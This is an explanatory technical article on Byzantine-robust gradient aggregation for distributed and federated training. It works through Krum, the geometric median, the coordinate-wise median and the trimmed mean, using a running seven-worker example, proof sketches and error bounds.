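# Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation in distributed and federated learning

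## Training across many machines when some of them misbehave

Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many machines when some of them may send wrong results. In ordinary distributed training, a central computer averages the results from the other machines. A single faulty or hostile machine can shift that average by any amount, so these methods replace the average with another function, such as a median, that a small group of bad inputs cannot move far. The best-known methods date from 2017 and 2018. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, an older problem in distributed computing about generals and traitors.

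### The training loop

A model can be treated here as a vector x of d numbers, called parameters. A cost function Q(x) measures how badly the model performs on the training data. The gradient of Q at x is a vector of d slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which Q increases fastest. Training moves x a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Since computing the exact gradient would require a pass over the whole dataset at every step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch.

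To go faster, engineers split the work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual arrangement, in which one server holds the parameters and n workers compute gradients. In round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Each worker i draws its own mini-batch, computes a gradient estimate Vᵢ from it and sends that vector back. The server then combines the n vectors with an aggregation rule F and updates the model:

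xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here γₜ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step length. In standard practice, F is the plain average or a close variant.

Federated learning runs the same loop on devices that belong to other people. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private or too large to upload. The data stay on the device, and the worker (here called a client) sends only an update. In FedSGD, the simplest version, each client computes the gradient over its local data, and the server averages the gradients, weighting each client by its share of the training examples. In FedAvg, which uses less communication, each client takes several gradient steps and returns the resulting model, and the server averages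 the models. With a single local step, the two methods are equivalent. In both, the server must combine a set of vectors into one. McMahan and colleagues assumed that clients follow the protocol; they mentioned corrupted updates as a practical problem but did not study them.

### Why honest workers disagree

Suppose a model has a single parameter, so each gradient is one number, and five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The values differ even though no worker made a mistake, because each computed its gradient on a different random sample.

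The mean of the five values is 1.02. This is the honest average, the quantity the server is trying to estimate. The scatter of the values around it is the honest spread. The variance measures this scatter by averaging the squared distances from 1.02, which gives 0.0536. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.23, and has the advantage of being in the same units as the gradients. For vectors with many coordinates, the squared distance is the squared length of the difference between each vector and the mean.

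Theorems in this field usually assume that honest workers' gradient estimates are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true gradient on average, and that their variance stays below some bound σ². Workers can reduce the variance by using larger mini-batches. As Blanchard and colleagues note, however, averaging over a mini-batch divides the standard deviation by only the square root of the batch size, so reducing it from 0.23 to 0.023 takes a hundred times as many examples per step. In ordinary training, the noise matters less because averaging over workers cancels much of it. It matters more when some workers are hostile, because a server that receives 0.7 cannot tell whether the value came from an unlucky sample or deliberate manipulation.

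### Byzantine workers

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but traitors may do anything. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) applies the idea to computer components, defining a Byzantine failure as arbitrary and even malicious behaviour, possibly in collusion with other failed components. Schneider notes that this is the weakest possible assumption about the effects of a failure. A system built on it therefore does not depend on correctly guessing how components will fail.

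These failures can happen without an attacker. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets as causes alongside deliberate attack. Hardware can also cause them through silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error signal. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), this accounted for 1.4% of unexpected interruptions of the graphics processors (GPUs) that trained the language model Llama 3, and it occurred every week or two during the training of Gemini. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared healthy machines with ones that a cloud provider had removed from service for this defect. Most of the errors in the gradients were small, but they could still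 change a model's final weights, and in some cases they caused spikes in the training loss. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into GPU matrix multiplications and found a similar range of effects, from what looked like harmless numerical noise to lasting divergence of the parameters. The size of an error also doesn't show how much harm it will do. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes some errors that fade as training goes on and others that bias later updates and do permanent damage.

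These hardware studies show that wrong vectors reach real training runs without anyone noticing. They give no reason to think that the errors are adversarial, since a broken chip's errors do not depend on the other workers' gradients and are not coordinated with those of other broken chips. The case for assuming adversarial errors rests mainly on federated learning, where the workers belong to strangers, some of whom may want the model to fail.

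The usual threat model therefore assumes nearly the worst case. At most f of the n workers are Byzantine, and these workers may collude and are omniscient. In Blanchard and colleagues' formulation, they know the aggregation rule and see every honest vector before choosing their own. Sending nothing gives a worker no advantage, because the server substitutes a zero vector. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) adds the assumption that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training. The server knows the bound f, but not which workers are Byzantine or whether there are fewer than f of them. Few real attackers see every honest gradient, but the assumption is convenient because a guarantee that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against one that knows less.

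The convention of stating the guarantee as a maximum count, f, rather than as a probability of failure comes from fault-tolerant computing. Schneider defends it by arguing that it separates what the design achieves from how reliable the parts are. However, the theorem does not cover f + 1 bad workers, so whoever deploys the system needs another reason to believe that f is large enough.

The model assumes that the server is honest. Each worker sends one vector to the server, which combines them, so no worker can send conflicting messages to different machines. Blanchard and colleagues remark that operators could replicate the server by classical methods to remove this single point of failure. Without a trusted server, faulty machines can send conflicting messages, and Lamport and colleagues proved that agreement then requires more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest, unless messages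 carry unforgeable signatures. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, observe that a peer-to-peer network can simulate an algorithm designed for a trusted server provided that f < n/3.

### Why the workers cannot simply vote

The standard way to tolerate Byzantine machines, which at first sight should also work for training, is to run the same program on several machines. If every copy starts in the same state and receives the same inputs in the same order, all the working copies will produce the same output. Schneider explains that 2f + 1 copies are then enough to tolerate f Byzantine failures, because at least f + 1 outputs are correct and identical, so a majority vote identifies the correct output and shows that any machine that disagrees is faulty.

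This remedy depends on exact agreement, which is easily lost even on healthy hardware. To isolate the effects of bad chips, Ma and colleagues had to force the computation to run deterministically and keep the healthy and unhealthy machines in step. In distributed SGD, workers use different data by design, so their results don't agree exactly. No two of the five honest values above are equal. If two Byzantine workers are added and both send −10, that becomes the only value with more than one vote, so a server that chose the most common value would choose the attackers' value.

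One could restore agreement by giving every worker the same mini-batch. Blanchard and colleagues reject this because every machine would have to receive the same data and repeat the same heavy computation, which defeats the purpose of having many machines. (Schemes that repeat only part of the work come up later, under trusted data and repeated computation.) In federated learning, workers cannot share a mini-batch at all, because the data may not leave the device. The workers could instead agree on an update that one of them proposes, but nobody could check that the proposer computed it from real data. So the server receives n different vectors, at least n − f of them from honest workers, and must estimate the average of the honest workers' vectors as closely as it can without knowing which ones they are.

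### What one bad worker does to an average

The same example illustrates all the rules below: n = 7, f = 2, honest values 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and Byzantine values −10 and −10. The seven values sum to −14.9, so their plain mean is about −2.13, while the honest values average 1.02. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter should fall by about 0.10, but the plain mean makes it rise by about 0.21.

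A bigger pool of honest workers would dilute these particular values, but it would not help against an attacker who can count. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear combination of the workers' vectors survives even one Byzantine worker. Let the aggregation rule be

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

with fixed weights, none of them zero, and let U be any vector the attacker would like the server to use. Suppose that worker n is Byzantine. It sends

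Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and F equals U exactly, which completes the proof. In the seven-worker example, suppose one of the two Byzantine workers sends a plausible 1.0 and the second wants the mean to be −5. The other six values sum to 6.1, so the second worker achieves this by sending 7 × (−5) − 6.1 = −41.1.

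An attacker who controls a single update also controls the model. To set the parameters to some vector x*, the attacker chooses U = (xₜ − x*)/γₜ, and the next step of SGD lands on x*. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that one Byzantine node can make an algorithm that uses the plain mean converge to any model the node chooses.

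The result also covers the weighted averages used in federated learning, because they are linear combinations. Reducing a worker's weight does not protect the server, since an attacker can compensate by dividing its vector by λₙ. For example, a worker with a weight of one thousandth can send a vector a thousand times as long. A weight of zero would work, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server would first have to know which worker is Byzantine. The attacker needs to see the honest vectors only to control the aggregate exactly. One enormous vector is enough to wreck a training run, and a bug can produce one as easily as an attacker can. Any rule that tolerates a Byzantine worker must be non-linear, so that each vector's influence depends on how it compares with the rest.

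### The limit at one half

Even non-linear rules cannot guarantee a bounded error when half of the workers are Byzantine. Suppose that n is even, f = n/2, and half of the workers send a while the other half send b. The honest average is a if the first half is honest and b if the second half is. The server receives the same vectors in both cases, so a deterministic rule returns the same output v. By the triangle inequality, the distances from v to a and from v to b add up to at least the distance from a to b, so in one of the two cases v is at least half that distance from the honest average. The attackers can place their vector arbitrarily far away, so the error has no bound. The same argument applies to randomized rules if we replace the distances from v with their expected values.

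Karimireddy and colleagues give this argument in their appendix and stress that it holds even if the server knows that all honest vectors are identical, so the server can fail even without noise. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) gives a version for learning algorithms that can have as many training examples as they require and need only succeed with high probability. In this version, one group of users has −1 as its true answer, another group of equal size has 1, and either group might be the honest one. To succeed in both cases, the algorithm would have to output a number within 1/2 of both answers with probability at least one third, but no such number exists. The argument still holds if the total number of users is odd and one user belongs to neither group.

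If fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine and the honest workers all send the same vector, the server can recover that vector exactly by taking the one the majority sent. When honest vectors differ, an honest majority guarantees much less, and the remaining error depends on both f and how much the honest vectors differ. Seven workers could in principle tolerate three Byzantine ones, but the running example uses two because Krum, the first of the rules to come with a proof, requires n > 2f + 2. With two Byzantine workers, seven is the smallest n that meets this condition.

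## Krum and the geometric median

### Choosing the vector closest to all the others

Instead of averaging the vectors it receives, the server could output the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues found that this rule tolerates only one Byzantine worker, even though it should reject outliers, which are far from the other vectors.

Choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others fails because that sum grows with a vector's distance from the mean of all the vectors, also called the barycentre. The rule therefore picks the vector nearest the mean, which attackers can move. One Byzantine worker sends a remote vector that pulls the barycentre away from the honest vectors, and an accomplice sends the barycentre itself, which the rule then selects.

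Suppose the two attackers in the seven-worker example want the server to use −5. One sends −35.1 and the other sends −5. The seven values then sum to −35, so their mean is −5. The sum of squared distances is about 1,087 for −5 and about 1,315 for 0.7, the best of the honest values, so the server chooses −5. A lone attacker cannot do this, because its vector can equal the overall mean only if it sends the mean of the honest vectors, which does no harm.

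Another option is to ignore remote vectors altogether. The server could examine every subset of n − f vectors and keep the one with the smallest distance between its two farthest members. Blanchard and colleagues regard this as more robust but too computationally demanding, since the number of subsets grows exponentially. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the server would have to compare about 159 billion subsets at every training step.

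### How Krum works

Krum keeps the idea of picking the most central vector, but it measures how central a vector is only by its nearest neighbours. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each worker i, it finds the n − f − 2 vectors closest to Vᵢ and adds up their squared distances from Vᵢ. The total is the worker's score, s(i).
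3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score. If several workers tie, it takes the one with the smallest identifier.

In the running example, n − f − 2 = 3, so each score is a sum of three squared distances. The two Byzantine workers again send −10.

| Vector | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.11 |
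| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| −10 (each) | −10, 0.7, 0.9 | 233.30 |

Krum returns 0.9, 0.12 below the honest average of 1.02. It also withstands the collusion described above. If the attackers send −35.1 and −5, the three nearest neighbours of −5 are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives it a score of about 103. The vector at −35.1 no longer helps −5 get selected, because the score counts only the three nearest neighbours.

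The proof depends on each score using n − f − 2 neighbours. At most f − 1 of a Byzantine vector's neighbours can also be Byzantine, so when n > 2f + 2 some must be honest, and the vector can only get a low score by lying close to them. In the table, each −10 has one Byzantine neighbour at distance zero, and its two honest neighbours account for its entire score. The number of neighbours also limits how much Byzantine vectors can raise an honest worker's score. Each worker has f + 1 vectors outside its neighbourhood, and at most f of those can be Byzantine, so at least one honest vector lies farther away than all of its neighbours. A Byzantine neighbour therefore adds no more to an honest worker's score than an honest vector could.

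Comparing all pairs takes O(n²d) time, according to *Brief Announcement*, a short version of the paper by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues. The full preprint adds a term for sorting the distances, which is negligible when d is large. With 51 workers there are 1,275 pairs, and each comparison covers all d coordinates, so Krum processes about 25 times as many coordinates as a plain average. The time grows only linearly with d, which matters because d can be in the billions.

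### What the theorem guarantees

To say what a good aggregation rule must achieve, Blanchard and colleagues defined (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient and let G stand for an unbiased honest estimate of it. The honest vectors are independent draws of G, while the f Byzantine vectors come from an omniscient attacker. A rule with output F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, if it satisfies two conditions wherever the Byzantine workers stand in the list:

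(i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of G, E‖G‖^r₁ · E‖G‖^r₂ · …, whose exponents add up to r.

Here E denotes an average over the honest workers' random samples, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. Condition (i) therefore requires that subtracting the output moves the parameters downhill on average. With a single parameter, the expected output must have the same sign as g and be at least (1 − sin α) times as large. With any number of parameters, the condition holds whenever E F lies within ‖g‖ sin α of g.

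Condition (ii) limits how erratic the output can be. A rule's output could point the right way on average and still occasionally be so long that a single step ruins the model. Convergence proofs for ordinary SGD already assume that honest gradients are rarely this long, and condition (ii) requires the same of the aggregate.

The theorem states that Krum satisfies both conditions if

2f + 2 < n and η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

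where

η(n, f) = √( 2 [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] ).

The angle α then satisfies sin α = η(n, f) · √d · σ / ‖g‖, where σ² is the variance per coordinate and √d · σ is the standard deviation of the whole gradient vector. Because the distance combines the noise from all d coordinates, an attacker's room to deviate grows like √d. A later rule called Bulyan addresses this weakness.

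With 51 workers, of which 12 may be Byzantine, the fraction inside the square brackets is (444 + 5,472)/25 = 236.64. Adding n − f = 39 and doubling gives 551.28, whose square root is 23.48. The theorem therefore applies only if the noise in an honest gradient is less than about 1/23 of the gradient's length. If a worker's noise is as large as the gradient, the worker would need a mini-batch more than 551 times as large to meet the condition. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) lists the same requirement, with the same constant, for the version of Krum in its experiments.

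Even the running example does not meet the theorem's condition. For n = 7 and f = 2, η is about 7.35. If we treat 1.02 as the true gradient and 0.23 as the noise, η times the noise is about 1.7, which is larger than the gradient. Krum still returned a good value, but the theorem did not guarantee it.

Part of the gap comes from the proof. When Krum picks an honest vector, there is little to prove, because an honest vector is already an unbiased estimate. The difficult case is when Krum picks a Byzantine vector. That vector's score is no higher than any honest worker's, and the neighbourhood argument bounds every honest score by distances between honest vectors. This limits how far the chosen vector can be from the honest vectors around it. To combine the cases, the proof adds up the possible error for every worker that Krum might choose, even though Krum chooses only one. As a result, η is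 large even without Byzantine workers. With f = 0, η reduces to √(2n), about 10 for 51 workers. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would suffice.

### Why training may stop short of a minimum

The noise condition also limits how much of a training run the convergence theorem covers. As training approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise from random mini-batches generally does not. Eventually η · √d · σ exceeds the length of the gradient, and the guarantee about direction no longer holds.

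Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero with probability one, but they assume that the noise condition holds at every point x. Where the gradient is zero, this assumption would require the honest workers to have no noise. They therefore interpret the result more modestly, as showing that the parameters reach a region where ‖∇Q‖ ≤ η · √d · σ, meaning that the cost function is almost flat there. Inside that region, noise in the honest gradients can mask Byzantine gradients that bias the server's choice. For 51 workers with f = 12 and √d · σ = 0.1, the region contains every point where the gradient is shorter than about 2.35.

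A learning rate that shrinks over time, the usual remedy for noise, does not solve this. The theorem already assumes such a schedule, in which the learning rates sum to infinity, so that training can move the parameters any distance, and their squares have a finite sum. Random errors cancel out because their directions vary between rounds, but attackers can push in the same direction every round, creating a bias that does not cancel.

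The theorem also requires that the cost function be smooth and non-negative, and that the first four moments of the honest gradients not grow too quickly with the parameters. Far from the origin, the gradient must point roughly outwards, so that each step brings the parameters back. The cost function need not be convex, which is helpful for neural networks, but the flat region may then surround a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the cost is not at a minimum. Ordinary SGD on non-convex problems has the same limitation.

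### The price of using one gradient

The 2017 preprint by Blanchard and colleagues contained no experiments. The conference version added experiments on two small datasets, MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and spambase (4,601 emails). According to the conference paper's published reviews, the model for MNIST was a small neural network, and honest workers used mini-batches of only three examples. Krum did much better than averaging when a third of the workers were Byzantine, but much worse when none were.

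A further experiment compared errors at round 500 for different mini-batch sizes to measure how much this robustness reduces accuracy. One reviewer pointed out that 500 rounds with 100 examples each add up to 50,000, less than one pass through MNIST, so the comparison covered only an early phase of training. Another voted against the paper, arguing that nobody would accept such a loss of accuracy unless they were sure that about a third of their machines would misbehave.

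Krum outputs one worker's gradient and discards the rest, so it loses the noise reduction that averaging provides. With 51 honest workers whose noise is independent, the average has about one seventh of the standard deviation of a single gradient, while Krum's output is roughly as noisy as a single gradient.

Multi-Krum recovers much of this precision by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores. In the running example, m = 3 selects 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, whose average is 1.0. With m = n − f = 5, it selects exactly the honest values and returns their average, 1.02. It excludes the attackers' values here because they are extreme. A Byzantine vector close to the honest ones could score low enough to enter the average.

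In the original preprint, Multi-Krum selected one vector with Krum, removed it from the list and repeated the process until it had m vectors, which multiplied the computation by m. Blanchard and colleagues mentioned the faster alternative of computing the scores once and taking the m vectors with the lowest scores, but left its resilience as an open problem. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define Multi-Krum as this one-pass version in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They cite experimental comparisons, including those in the original conference paper, in which it beats Krum on robustness and training speed, and they note that some researchers now test only Multi-Krum. The one-pass version is also available in Flower, a software framework for federated learning, whose *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* treats Krum as the special case in which the server selects a single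 vector.

Theory supports this preference. The upper bounds that Bareilles and colleagues give for Multi-Krum's worst-case error are never worse than those for Krum. It is less clear who first proved that Multi-Krum is robust. Bareilles and colleagues describe their proof as the first, but *Supplementary proofs : AGGREGATHOR*, a technical report accompanying an earlier training system, had already claimed proofs of convergence and weak Byzantine resilience. The report also put Multi-Krum's speed relative to averaging at √(m/n) when no workers are Byzantine. With n = 51 workers, this is about 0.14 for m = 1 and 0.87 for m = 39.

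*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant of Krum that relaxes the requirement that n exceed 2f + 2. It scores each vector by its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours, one more than in the original, and tolerates any f < n/2. The argument about neighbourhoods still works because an honest worker now has only f vectors outside its neighbourhood, so if a Byzantine vector is inside it, an honest one must be outside. The extra neighbour can change which vector is selected. In the running example, 1.0 rather than 0.9 has the lowest score when four neighbours are used instead of three.

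### The geometric median

Krum discards remote vectors. The geometric median keeps every vector but limits the influence of each one. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, define it as the point y that minimises the sum of plain, unsquared distances to the inputs:

‖y − V₁‖ + ‖y − V₂‖ + … + ‖y − Vₙ‖

The geometric median need not be one of the inputs. If the distances were squared, the minimiser would be the ordinary average. With squared distances, each input pulls on the minimiser in proportion to its distance, so one remote vector can move the average anywhere, whereas with plain distances the pull is equally strong at any distance. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, the middle value of the sorted list. In the running example this is again 0.9, and it would stay 0.9 if the attackers replaced −10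 with −10 million.

In higher dimensions a short calculation gives the bound. Suppose that every honest vector lies within a distance r of the honest average. Measure all vectors from that average, so that it becomes the origin, and let z be the geometric median. Since z minimises the total distance, its total is no larger than the origin's:

Σ ‖z − Vᵢ‖ ≤ Σ ‖Vᵢ‖

By the triangle inequality, each honest term on the left is at least ‖z‖ − r, and each Byzantine term is at least ‖Vᵢ‖ − ‖z‖. The lengths of the Byzantine vectors then appear on both sides and cancel, however large they are. What remains is

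‖z‖ ≤ [ 2(n − f) / (n − 2f) ] · r

Chen and colleagues use this bound. The factor is about 3.3 for 7 workers with 2 Byzantine, 2.9 for 51 workers with 12 Byzantine, and 52 for 51 workers with 25 Byzantine, so the guarantee becomes weak as the Byzantine fraction approaches the limit of one half. The bound also depends on r, so attackers can still cause an error about as large as the disagreement among the honest vectors.

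To reduce that disagreement, Chen and colleagues have the server divide the workers into k batches, average the gradients within each batch and take the geometric median of the k averages. Setting k = 1 gives the plain average, and k = n gives the geometric median of all the vectors. A single Byzantine worker can corrupt its batch's average, so more than half of the batches must contain none. With 50 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the server could use 25 batches of two, and at least 13 would contain no Byzantine workers.

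Their convergence theorem assumes that the data on all the machines come from the same distribution and that the expected loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). The loss of a neural network generally is not. Each worker computes its gradient on all of its local data. If N is the total number of training examples, the error in the parameters falls to the order of √(df/N) after about log N rounds. The best possible rate without failures is √(d/N), so protection against f Byzantine workers increases the error by at most a factor of about √f, or 3.5 for f = 12. The theorem holds even if the attacker controls a different set of machines in every round, which many analyses do not allow.

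The geometric median has no general closed-form solution, so the server has to approximate it. The standard method, Weiszfeld's algorithm, starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the vectors. Each vector's weight is one divided by its distance from the current guess, so distant vectors count for less. Starting from the plain mean of −2.13 in the running example, the next three guesses are about −0.51, 0.34 and 0.69. The guess then moves more slowly towards 0.9.

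Stopping the geometric median computation early weakens the protection slightly. Chen and colleagues show that an approximate solution can add an error proportional to the length of the longest input, which restores some of the influence that long inputs lose under the exact geometric median. They propose that the server first discard any batch average above a certain length, then compute the median accurately enough to make the remaining error negligible.

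Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, adapted the geometric median to federated systems that use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals a weighted average of the clients' vectors to the server but hides the individual vectors. Krum needs the distances between individual vectors, so it cannot run under this protocol. Weiszfeld's algorithm needs only weighted averages, so it can run if each client computes its own weight. The paper also set a minimum for the distance used to compute each weight, so that the algorithm never divides by zero. Three to five iterations gave a good solution, and the experiments used three, which tripled the communication in each round.

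This arrangement protects against fewer kinds of misbehaviour than Krum does. It tolerates a corrupted client that sends an arbitrary model, but only if the client then reports its weight honestly and keeps the model fixed during the averaging. Pillutla and colleagues exclude fully Byzantine clients, and they state that no method built only from calls to a secure average can withstand such clients. Like FedAvg, their method combines the clients' models instead of their gradients.

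The experiments compared the geometric median with FedAvg on handwritten characters spread over 1,000 simulated devices and on next-character prediction for Shakespeare's plays, with each of 628 roles as a device. In the harshest test, corrupted devices chose their models so that the weighted average became the negative of what it should have been. FedAvg diverged in almost every case, while training with the geometric median converged. However, this attack targeted the average rather than the geometric median. In a milder test, the corrupted devices trained on photographic negatives of the characters or on reversed text. The geometric median gave better accuracy than FedAvg with a linear model, but performed about as well with neural networks.

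## Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and Bulyan

Krum and the geometric median treat each gradient as one point in d-dimensional space. The server can also aggregate one coordinate at a time, combining the n numbers that the workers sent for each parameter with a robust rule for single numbers to get that coordinate of the update. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the two best-known rules of this kind, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

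### The rules on a single coordinate

The coordinate-wise median sorts the workers' values in each coordinate and takes the middle one. In the running example the sorted values are −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, so the median is 0.9. With several parameters, it generally differs from the geometric median. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). This is not a weighted average of the three vectors, because the coordinates of any such average add up to 1.

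The trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f. In the example, the server drops the two −10s along with 1.1 and 1.4, and averages 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 to get about 0.87. It loses two honest values because it has to trim both ends without knowing which one the attackers chose. It also has to know f or an upper limit on it, which the median does not require.

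Some rules trim by distance from a centre instead. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) proposed the "mean around median", which averages the n − f values nearest the median. *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) proposed averaging the n − f values nearest the trimmed mean. Both are trimmed averages in a loose sense, so papers may use that name for different rules. The rules can behave quite differently, as the running example shows when the two attackers switch from −10 to a more moderate 0.5 while the honest average stays at 1.02.

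| Rule | Attackers send −10 | Attackers send 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −2.13 | 0.87 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mean around median | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Phocas | 1.02 | 0.84 |

Keeping the values nearest the centre works perfectly when the attackers send −10, because all five honest values are closer to the centre. When the attackers send 0.5, this method does slightly worse than the trimmed mean, because one of their values is closer to the centre than the honest 1.4 and replaces it.

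### Why extreme values gain nothing

The median and the trimmed mean are the same in both columns because the attackers' values affect them only through their place in the sorted order. An attacker cannot pull the output lower than it would by sending the lowest honest value. If both attackers send 0.7, the median is still 0.9 and the trimmed mean 0.87.

With an honest majority, the median always lies between the smallest and largest honest values, since fewer than half of the values can be above the largest or below the smallest. Every value that remains after trimming also lies in this range. If a Byzantine value above all the honest ones remained, the f values the server removed from the top would be at least as large, and so also Byzantine. There would then be f + 1 Byzantine workers, more than the assumed maximum of f.

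Attackers can still choose where in the honest range the output falls. By sending two low values, two high values or something in between, they can place the median anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and the trimmed mean anywhere from 0.87 to 1.17. They can do this separately for each of the d coordinates.

This freedom probably explains an odd result in the Phocas paper. Xie and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 20 workers, six of which sent the negative sum of the honest gradients multiplied by 10²⁰. Phocas trained as if there had been no attack, while the trimmed mean converged to a bad model. Trimming removes values this large, so the factor of 10²⁰ cannot have been the cause. But when all the attackers' values lie on the same side of the honest ones, the server also trims the honest values at the opposite end. This biases the mean of the remaining values toward the attackers' side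 in every coordinate. Phocas keeps the honest values because the Byzantine ones are much farther from the trimmed mean, but attackers could remove this advantage by sending moderate values.

Working by coordinate also protects against a kind of failure that Krum cannot handle. Xie and colleagues consider errors that corrupt individual numbers, for instance when a faulty network link flips bits. Every worker's vector may then contain a few corrupted numbers, even though only a minority of the values in any one coordinate are wrong. Any rule that outputs one of the received vectors, as Krum does, will pass on some of the errors. When they flipped bits in one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates, only the trimmed mean and Phocas withstood the errors.

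### How much noise the rules tolerate

The median also satisfies the (α, f)-Byzantine resilience that Blanchard and colleagues defined for Krum, under a milder noise condition. In each coordinate the median lies between two honest values, so its squared error is at most that of the worst honest value, and therefore at most the sum of all n − f honest squared errors. Adding up the coordinates gives an expected squared error of at most (n − f) · dσ². Xie and colleagues accordingly require

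√(n − f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* lists the same constant. For 51 workers with 12 Byzantine, √(n − f) is about 6.2, compared with 23.5 for Krum and, by the formula in the same paper by Xie and colleagues, 18.0 for the geometric median. The running example, which failed Krum's condition, passes this one, since √5 × 0.23 is about 0.52 and the honest average is 1.02. The bound is crude, however. It grows as honest workers join, although more honest workers make the median more accurate.

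For the trimmed mean, Xie and colleagues bound the expected squared error by

[ 2(f + 1)(n − f) / (n − 2f)² ] · dσ².

With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the factor is about 1.4 for the trimmed mean, so its error bound is not much larger than the error of a single honest gradient. The factor is about 12 for Phocas and 1,181 for Krum. These are proven upper bounds, and they may not rank the rules correctly in practice. For example, Phocas has a weaker bound than the trimmed mean but did better in the test above.

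### Error rates and the best possible rate

These bounds describe one round. Yin and colleagues asked how far the final parameters end up from the best ones, given a fixed amount of data. In their setting each worker holds s training examples from one common distribution and computes its gradient on all of them in every round. If we leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d, the errors are of the following order:

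trimmed mean: (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns)

median: (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s

The term 1/√(ns) is the sampling error from a total of ns examples, and it remains even if every worker is honest. The term (f/n)/√s is the error that Byzantine workers can add. An honest worker's gradient typically has an error of order 1/√s, and attackers who make up a fraction f/n of the workers can shift the result by about f/n times that amount.

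The last term, 1/s, appears only for the median. If the distribution of per-example gradients is skewed, its median differs from its mean. Averaging s examples makes the distribution more symmetric, which shrinks the gap between median and mean by a factor of √s relative to the spread. The spread also shrinks by √s, so the gap is of order 1/s.

For 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the terms come out as follows. The hidden constants mean that only the comparisons carry information.

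| | s = 2,500 | s = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| (f/n)/√s | 0.0047 | 0.047 |
| 1/√(ns) | 0.0028 | 0.028 |
| 1/s | 0.0004 | 0.040 |
| Trimmed mean, total | 0.0075 | 0.075 |
| Median, total | 0.0079 | 0.115 |

With 2,500 examples per worker, the median and the trimmed mean have almost the same error. With 25, the median's error is about 1.5 times that of the trimmed mean. In both columns the Byzantine term exceeds the sampling error, as it does whenever f is greater than √n, here about 7. Adding workers at the same Byzantine share reduces only the sampling error. Reducing the Byzantine term requires more data per worker or a smaller share of Byzantine workers.

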